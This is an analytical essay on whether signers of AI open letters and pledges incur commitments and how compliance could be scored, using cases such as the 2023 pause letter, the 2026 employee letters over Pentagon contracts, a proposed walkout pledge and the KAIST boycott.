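The first condition is there because asking the council to do something implies nothing about what the residents should do. The second follows from the ordinary idea that nobody can have a duty to do what she can't. The third excludes cases like the two-lab game, where the act is worth doing only if others do it too.

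Suppose some residents sign a letter reading "We call on everyone in this street to drive at no more than 20", and one of them drives at 40 the next morning. She meets all three conditions: she lives in the street, she controls her own car, and a child who steps in front of it is safer at 20 whatever the neighbours do. She made no promise, but she owes her neighbours an explanation, and if she has none they can reasonably call her a hypocrite.

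If the letter had asked everyone to leave their cars at home on Friday so that children could play in the road, the third condition would fail. One person leaving their car at home wouldn't make the road safe, so a signer who saw everyone else driving could drive too.

An implied commitment is weaker than a pledge, because the signer hasn't invited anyone to rely on her and can end it by saying publicly that she was wrong. A scorekeeper should therefore list such cases separately from the compliance record, as conduct that doesn't fit the signer's own request. There would be few of them, because most signers of AI petitions don't meet the first condition. A professor who called on AI labs to pause in 2023 didn't run a lab, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were asking the US government for help.

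### Elon Musk and the pause letter

Musk signed the 2023 call for a pause and founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. Critics concluded that he wanted his rivals to stop so he could catch up.

Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the letter's date, and announced it in July. The signers addressed "all AI labs", so he was arguably an addressee when he signed, though few people knew it. He controlled the company and could have kept it from training anything. The first two conditions therefore hold. The third doesn't, because the signers wanted the pause to include all key actors, so Musk's signature didn't commit him to stopping while OpenAI and Google carried on. The same is true of Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI when he signed.

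xAI also may not have done anything the signers had asked labs not to do. Their request covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it didn't apply to hiring researchers or buying chips. xAI released its first model, Grok, in November 2023, and according to xAI's own published results, it was weaker than GPT-4.

The complaint still has some merit. The two-lab game gives an excuse to a lab that is already racing, but Musk was starting a new one. A newcomer has no lead to lose by staying out, and each additional lab makes a pause harder to arrange because it adds another key actor. Musk could argue that a safer lab at the frontier would improve everyone's chances. That might be true of some lab, but any founder could make the same argument. So he can be accused of making the pause he asked for less likely, and a scorekeeper should record "no commitment" for him on the pause letter. The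 2018 weapons pledge, in which he did promise something, should be scored separately.

If the signers had instead called on each lab to stop regardless of what the others did, Musk would have met all three conditions, and training a model stronger than GPT-4 that summer would have required an explanation.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic until Friday the 27th to let the military use its AI for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to keep limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and by Thursday evening more than 200 of their employees had signed an open letter about it.

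Axios reported that the signers wrote that the Pentagon was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* quotes in full the sentence stating what they wanted. They "hope our leaders will put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people autonomously without human oversight.

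The title, "We Will Not Be Divided", is worded as a pledge but states an aim, because no signer can prevent Google and OpenAI from being divided. "We hope our leaders will" is a polite petition to the leaders of both companies.

The list grew quickly. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported nearly 900 signers by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put the number at almost a thousand. Most of the signers worked at Google. One forum user counted 98 from OpenAI in early March, which would be about 1% of a workforce that Axios put at under 10,000. The remaining 800 or so would be about 0.4% of the workforce of Google's parent company.

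Turner wrote a separate petition inside Google, addressed to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean. He wanted Dean to know that his colleagues would back him if he opposed a deal. The Decoder reported more than 100 signatures, and Turner puts the number at about 250.

OpenAI's Sam Altman voiced support for Anthropic's position, but on Friday afternoon of the same week he told staff at a company meeting that an agreement with the Pentagon was emerging (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). OpenAI announced the deal within hours of Anthropic's refusal.

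OpenAI signed with the Pentagon knowing exactly where Anthropic stood, which was awkward for the theory behind the letter. The signers of the letter had written that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". That is wrong in a prisoner's dilemma. A lab that knows the other will refuse still gets 4 by giving in and 3 by refusing, so giving in is just as tempting. Knowing helps only if giving in alone is worth less than 3, perhaps because customers would leave or staff would revolt.

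The backlash may have changed the scores a little. Kahn reported that critics started a campaign to get people to abandon ChatGPT, and that Anthropic's Claude overtook it as the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. Gold reported in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* that Altman conceded the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

It isn't obvious whether OpenAI did what the signers wanted, because they had asked their leaders to refuse two uses, not every contract. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI accepts "all lawful purposes" but says it has kept the same two limits as Anthropic and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. It provides the models only through the cloud, runs the safety filters itself and keeps its own cleared staff involved. On 2 March it announced new contract language that rules out intentional domestic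 surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers.

The weapons clause is weaker. It bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, pointed out that the department can change its policies at any time. OpenAI replies that the contract locks in today's policies and that a cloud service couldn't run a fully autonomous weapon anyway. Gao called the added restrictions "window dressing". Since outsiders have seen only part of the contract, OpenAI's outcome record should read "partly fulfilled at best", with the weapons clause marked as disputed.

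The request to "stand together" failed. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School told Fortune (2026) that the other companies could have "closed ranks" but had let the administration "play them off against one another".

Google followed two months later. It signed on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), on terms that contain no binding limit on either use, so the entry for Google is "not fulfilled".

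### Does staying at the company contradict the signature?

Days after OpenAI's deal, the pseudonymous Hacker News user Imustaskforhelp posted the question *What will OpenAI employees do now who have signed notdividedorg petition*. Imustaskforhelp passed on another user's view that anyone still at OpenAI a month later would have shown their morals. A commenter added that signing a letter is a lot easier than giving up a million dollars a year.

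That is true, but it doesn't follow that the signers owed anyone a resignation. They had asked the leaders of their two companies to act together, and an ordinary engineer can't refuse a Pentagon contract. None of the three conditions holds for her. A chief executive who had signed would be in a different position. He would have struggled to explain why his company couldn't refuse alone, since Anthropic had done so, even though it lost its government contracts and was officially labeled a "supply chain risk".

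Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics operations since November 2024, announced her resignation on 7 March. According to Oreskovic (2026), in *A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal*, she wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". She said her resignation was "about principle, not people".

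Press reports of Kalinowski's resignation don't mention whether she signed the letter. Even if she did, the signers hadn't made a promise that she could keep by leaving or that her colleagues could break by staying.

Some of those who stayed kept objecting. The research scientist Aidan McLaughlin posted that he didn't think the deal "was worth it", and Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, wanted independent lawyers to examine the new wording, Gold reported. The company had changed its contract within three days of announcing it. Customers were leaving at the same time, so the staff's objections weren't the only pressure on the company, but an employee who stayed had some reason to think objecting could work.

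At Google, a letter against the April deal gathered about a thousand signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The company told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. A former employee who had resigned over Project Maven in 2018 said that layoffs had since weakened employees' position, and that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. DeepMind workers in Britain then tried to form what Fortune (2026) described as potentially the first union at a leading AI lab.

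Counting only resignations in the month after a deal would miss two others who left Google over its Pentagon contracts. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the deal, then resigned in October. A Google director had left in June, according to Collins (2026) in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*.

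Someone who leaves on principle also needs somewhere else to work. The user who started the Hacker News discussion suggested that Google might be a better employer for a disappointed OpenAI engineer. An engineer who moved there in March would have been working for a company with a more permissive Pentagon contract by the end of April. xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had agreed to similar terms by early May.

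Turner thinks people who signed the 2018 weapons pledge and remain at Google have three honest options. They can explain publicly how staying fits the pledge, say that they no longer hold to it and why, or quit. That's a fair demand of people who made a promise about their own conduct. Someone who signed only "We Will Not Be Divided" can simply answer that she asked her leaders to refuse, they didn't, and she still thinks they were wrong.

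If, after signing, she volunteered for the team adapting Gemini to pick targets without human oversight, it would be hard to believe that she had ever wanted her leaders to refuse. Volunteering would be evidence that she was insincere when she signed or had since changed her mind, but it would not break a promise.

Staying would have been a breach only if the signers had made a commitment about their own conduct, such as "If my employer permits either of these uses, I will resign within 30 days." Google's signers would have had until 27 May to resign, and OpenAI's until 29 March. OpenAI's signers would have spent that month disputing whether the contract permitted those uses. Far fewer than 900 people would probably have signed such a pledge.

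## Could people inside AI companies sign a pledge that can be checked?

Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 over its military contracts, but Google kept them. She also published her employment agreement, which bars researchers for life from voicing negative opinions of the company. Google DeepMind is now looking to amend that clause, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). An engineer considering refusing a project can't count on a result like that, but she can be fairly sure that she will lose income and that somebody else will do the work.

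A conditional pledge, which takes effect only if a stated condition is met, is one answer to this. Suppose a resident would happily leave her car at home on Friday so that children could play in the road, but sees no point in doing it alone. She could sign a promise reading "If 25 of the 30 households sign, I will leave my car at home on Friday." She would then give up her car for the day only if the road would be nearly empty, and would drive as usual if fewer households signed. The same kind of pledge could help with the two-lab game, where each lab would hold back only if the other did. It might also give employees some protection, since a company that can replace one engineer in a month would struggle to replace 300.

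### The walkout proposal

In May 2026 a contributor to the web forum LessWrong proposed such a pledge for employees of the frontier labs, the companies with the most capable AI models. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* was partly inspired by biologists who agreed to stop working towards "mirror life", organisms made of mirror-image versions of biological molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. Under the pledge, if at least N employees at each frontier lab sign, every signer will "walk away from [their] work on AI model advancement" for at least K months. The contributor left N and K open, and suggested counting seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

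The plan has four steps:

1. Organisers survey lab employees to find out whether they would sign any version of the pledge, and if not, what is stopping them.
2. If enough would, the organisers open a secure website. Signers give their real names and prove where they work, and the organisers keep the names confidential.
3. The website shows a running tally for each lab under a label such as "Org. A", so signers can see the trigger coming and prepare for it.
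4. When every lab reaches N, the organisers publish the names and the signers stop work on making models more capable.

The anonymous tallies are meant to protect signers from their employers, but they also make recruiting harder. If Org. F is far behind, its employees don't know they are holding everyone up. Outsiders can't check the tallies until the names are published, so they would have to trust whoever runs the website.

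The author suggests letting people withdraw if their circumstances change, and thinks they should withdraw if they leave the lab. This is reasonable, but someone could sign for the credit and then withdraw the day before the trigger without breaking a promise. Freezing most withdrawals once every lab has reached, say, 90% of N would deal with this.

"Walk away" could also mean taking holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or coming to work and refusing to do anything except safety research. The range of options would attract more signers. But although a journalist can probably find out whether an engineer is on leave, only her colleagues know whether she is working only on safety at the office. A signer could also keep her promise without giving up anything by taking a sabbatical she had already booked.

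The author couldn't lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted it. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have run the survey or launched the website.

### One signature short

Suppose the organisers set N at 100 and K at three months, and the tallies reach these invented numbers:

| Lab | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 410 | 340 | 260 | 150 | 120 | 105 | 99 | 1,484 |

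The pledge binds none of these 1,484 people because Lab G is one signature short. They can all keep making their models more capable without breaking a promise. If one more person at Lab G signs, all 1,485 have to stop.

Until then there is no compliance record. The breach rate among exposed signers, b/e in the earlier formula, is undefined because both numbers are zero. If organisers announced that every signer had kept the pledge so far, they would be claiming credit for something no signer had yet had to do.

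Once triggered, though, this pledge would be easier to score than almost any other letter by AI researchers. The scorekeeper would have names, employers, a start date and an end date, and nearly all the signers would have to act on the same day. The exceptions are signers already working on safety, who should be counted separately.

The author argues that even an untriggered pledge would impress governments more than an open letter, because it would show how many researchers were willing to pay a personal price. That depends on how likely they think they are to pay it. Suppose each of the five American and British-based labs has an 80% chance of reaching N, each of the two Chinese labs has a 20% chance, and the chances are independent. The chance that all seven get there is:

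0.8⁵ × 0.2² ≈ 1.3%

A signer who believes this has about a 1 in 76 chance of spending three months away from her work, an average loss of a little over one day. The figures are invented, and success at one lab would probably encourage signing at the others, so the real chance could be higher. But someone who signs a pledge that is unlikely to take effect risks little more than someone who signs a petition.

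Leaving out the Chinese labs would raise the chance to about 33% and make the signatures mean more, but it would also let Alibaba and DeepSeek catch up during the walkout. A reader of the proposal made a similar point about labs he trusted less. He estimated that they were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need people at xAI to take part.

The author also suggests that a failed pledge would help the case for regulation by showing that researchers are reluctant to act and the industry can't regulate itself. But employees might not sign because they don't trust the website. And if a full list and an empty one both count as reasons for governments to step in, the result is weak evidence about whether they should.

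### Verification, visas and dismissal

To keep the tallies accurate, the organisers have to confirm that each signer works where she says she does. They usually send a message to her work email address, which her employer may be able to read. A lawyer could instead look at her payslip and keep no copy, but signers would then depend on one person's discretion. The author doesn't think any method is free of risk. The worst outcome for signers would be a leak before the trigger, because they could lose their jobs over a walkout that never happened.

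The survey has a similar problem. In it, identifiable people would say whether they intend to defy their employers, so the author expects it to need approval from a research ethics board, and therefore a partner such as a university.

Foreign employees would take the biggest risk. By one estimate, about two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States studied elsewhere. Many have since become citizens or permanent residents, but someone on an H-1B work visa who loses her job has 60 days to find a new sponsor. If her employer fired her on the first day of a three-month walkout, she might have to leave the country before it ended. Researchers at Chinese labs might face government scrutiny as well as dismissal.

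American labour law would give signers little protection. Employers can generally hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or conditions, and it isn't clear that a strike to slow down AI would get even that much protection. The drafters could reduce the risk by asking signers to take only unused holiday, but few people have three months of it.

### The KAIST boycott

AI researchers have made at least one conditional pledge that worked, though they gave up very little by making it. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a military AI research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Toby Walsh, who later helped organise the weapons pledge, led a boycott. The signers wrote that they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to research involving it until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons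 "lacking meaningful human control". *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduces the letter and lists the signers, who included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

KAIST replied within hours, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban*. Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, denied that KAIST intended to develop such weapons and promised that it would do no research on them. The 56 signers called off the boycott on 9 April, five days after Conn's announcement.

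Unlike the walkout, this pledge took effect at once and ended when its condition was met, so a signer could in principle have broken it on the first day. But it lasted only five days, which is very little time to collect evidence, and probably few signers had planned a trip to KAIST that week. Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018) called it a "threatened" boycott, which seems about right.

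The letter did much better as a petition. It made a definite demand of a named addressee, and the addressee publicly met it almost immediately. The signers had asked for the same assurances before without getting them, so the boycott probably secured them.

However, they had demanded only a statement. Shin may have been describing what KAIST planned all along, and nothing in the published exchange allowed outsiders to inspect the centre. The end of the boycott doesn't show whether KAIST kept its promise.

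None of the 56 signers worked in South Korea, so they could threaten KAIST's reputation and foreign collaborations without risking their salaries. Employees of an AI company can't threaten their employer without taking that risk.

### Research strikes at Google DeepMind

At Google DeepMind in London, the people making the threat did have something to lose. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union there voted by 98% to seek recognition for their union and another, Unite. That figure is a share of the union's members, and Nolan noted that the staff as a whole had not voted. The members wanted Google to restore its old weapons commitment, create an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse to work on projects on moral grounds.

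They said they would consider "research strikes" if Google refused. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* quotes a Guardian report that strikers would hold back work likely to improve products such as Gemini significantly, while "avoiding detection" by continuing with smaller updates. An employee told The National (2026) that staff "would discuss" such a strike if the company ignored their concerns, which does not commit them to striking.

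On 19 May the company declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered to meet them through a state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explained that this opened a negotiating period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order a ballot on recognition. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED, quotes a union official complaining that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout.

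By 1 December the staff expected a ballot soon. It would cover 1,000 to 1,200 people, depending on the report. Nobody had reported a research strike. Liguori, who had been part of the union drive before she left, told Steinhorn, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

The lack of reports is weak evidence either way, because strikers who avoided detection wouldn't appear in any. Secrecy also rules out a compliance record, because an engineer who joined the strike and one who agreed to join but worked as hard as ever would both send in small updates. Secrecy might not even protect the strikers, because British law generally protects strikers from dismissal only if their union has held a ballot and given the employer notice.

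The demand for a right of refusal would be much more useful to a scorekeeper. If employees had to exercise the right in writing, every refusal would leave a dated document naming the project, which the 2018 weapons pledge lacks. But according to Steinhorn, Google DeepMind holds that the union could negotiate over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which projects its members work on, so even a successful ballot might not produce this right.

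The employees who spoke to Steinhorn thought they had to organise before AI could do their jobs. Lovely similarly argues that AI researchers in general will lose leverage as they automate their own work. Signers could then keep a promise to walk out without slowing their employers down much.

### How could signers create a record?

The simplest way to make a pledge checkable is to publish the signers' names. The checks on the Elsevier boycott depended on a public list, and the walkout's organisers would publish one once its trigger is met. But employees are often unwilling to be named, as the anonymous signatures on the 2026 letters showed.

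Signers could report whether they kept the pledge themselves. The best-documented example comes from Giving What We Can, whose main pledge is a lifetime promise to give at least 10% of one's income to highly effective charities. Every year it asks members to record their income and donations on an online dashboard, though its *How do you keep track of whether I follow through* explains that reporting is optional.

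About 59% of people who take the Giving What We Can pledge record a donation in their first year. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, found that only about 30% do so after five years. Some people may keep giving without reporting it, but surveys of those who didn't report found no meaningful sign that most of them were still giving. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that people drop out faster than the organisation had estimated.

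Whitfield accepts that not everyone keeps the Giving What We Can pledge, and expects fewer people to keep it as the years pass. The share still keeping it after five years could be below 30%, because someone can record a donation without giving a tenth of their income. When a reader asked about this, a staff member replied that the organisation had no reliable estimate of how many people were fulfilling the pledge. Giving What We Can deserves credit for publishing figures that make its own pledge look weaker, while organisers of open letters don't usually collect such figures.

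An AI pledge could improve on this by making the report part of the promise. If signers promise to publish a statement every March, anyone can see in April, without investigating, who has broken the pledge by not publishing one. Signers might still lie in their statements, and an employee might not be free to explain what she had refused, particularly under a contract like the one Liguori published.

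The third option is for outsiders to do the scoring. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and scored all 16 companies on each. They accepted only documents that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

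The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only a few months earlier. Two researchers scored each of the 480 combinations separately and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The coders of election promises had reached 93% agreement when judging whether governments delivered. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement between their two scorers to vague wording, such as a promise of "protecting children".

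The researchers gave a zero wherever they found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish only some of what they did, so a low score doesn't mean that a company broke its word. High scores can also mislead. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks. The average among the eight companies that do make them was about 84%, which is the better figure to use because only those companies had occasion to break the promise.

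With only 16 companies, one disputed score can change an average a lot. The study's summary gives the average for protecting model weights as 17%, but the results give 23%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which is scored 0% in one place and 100% in the other.

Some of this method would work for people. Scorers could break a pledge into its exact phrases, judge each signer independently and publish the evidence for every verdict. But they couldn't treat silence as failure. A large company has staff who write reports about its conduct, while an engineer doesn't routinely report on their own and may be under a duty of confidentiality. Averaging scores also wouldn't work for a promise to abstain, because a single lapse breaks it. Signers would also be harder to track than the few frontier labs, because a pledge may have thousands of them, they change jobs, and some have the same name.

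### Turning the superintelligence statement into a pledge

The 2025 statement on superintelligence is a petition, so its signers have no promise to keep. A version that could produce a compliance record might read:

> From 1 March 2027 to 28 February 2029, I will not do paid work on training or improving general-purpose AI models for any company on the attached list. I sign with my full name and current employer. Each March from 2027 to 2029, I will publish a statement of whether I have kept this promise.

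Every change makes the text easier to check, and most of them would drive people away:

| In the statement | In the pledge | What a scorekeeper gains | Likely cost in signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We call for a prohibition" | "I will not do paid work" | An act that each signer controls | About 85%, going by the two weapons letters |
| "the development of superintelligence" | "training or improving general-purpose AI models for any company on the attached list" | An employer and a job to look up | Nearly everyone who does this work now |
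| No end until scientists agree and the public is in favour | "From 1 March 2027 to 28 February 2029" | A date for the final score | Small, and a fixed end may attract some people |
| No duty to name an employer | "my full name and current employer" | A person to follow | About a quarter of lab employees, going by *Pacing the Frontier* |
| No duty to report | "I will publish a statement" | A breach that anyone can see | Unknown |

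The 85% comes from comparing two Future of Life Institute letters. Its 2015 petition on autonomous weapons has 34,378 signatures, and its 2018 pledge has 5,218, about 85% fewer. The comparison is rough because the letters came out in different years and with different publicity. The figure for names is the share of *Pacing the Frontier*'s first-day signers who stayed anonymous.

If 1,000 lab employees would sign the petition, these ratios suggest that about 150 would make a promise and 115 would put their names to it. If they reported as often as Giving What We Can's donors do in their first year, fewer than 70 would publish a statement. Even that estimate is far too optimistic, because many of these 1,000 would have to leave their jobs, which most signers of the 2018 pledge did not have to do.

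A pledge that can be checked can't use the word "superintelligence", because nobody can tell whether a given project will lead to it. Engineers at every lab could say they were working on something less advanced. A pledge based on employer and type of job would be much easier to check, but it would be too broad. It would cover someone who improves a chatbot's Welsh, and many people who want superintelligence banned have no objection to that work.

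Adding "once 100 employees of each listed company have signed" to the start of the pledge would win back some of the insiders, but it would also bring back the problem of the 1,484 people waiting for Lab G. Drafters have to choose between binding a few people now and possibly binding many later.

### Would anyone with something to lose sign?

A sceptic would expect the redrafted pledge to attract mostly people no AI company would hire, such as poets and retired professors. They would all keep it, and the organisers could announce a compliance rate close to 100%. This objection is largely right, since everyone who boycotted KAIST worked somewhere else, and a walkout would probably appeal most to employees with savings and a secure right to live in the country.

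The organisers could at least keep signers who would never do the work from making the result look stronger than it is. The sign-up form should ask whether the signer has done the work covered by the pledge, or been offered it, in the past year, and the organisers should publish the number who say yes separately. If 5,000 people signed and 40 said yes, the number to report would be 40.

Doctoral students in machine learning may be the best people to ask. More of them might be willing to sign, because they have no AI company salary or stock options to give up. Keeping the promise might still cost them money, since many will receive offers from the listed companies within a couple of years. A scorekeeper could also check on them fairly easily in March 2029, because new graduates usually announce where they have gone to work.
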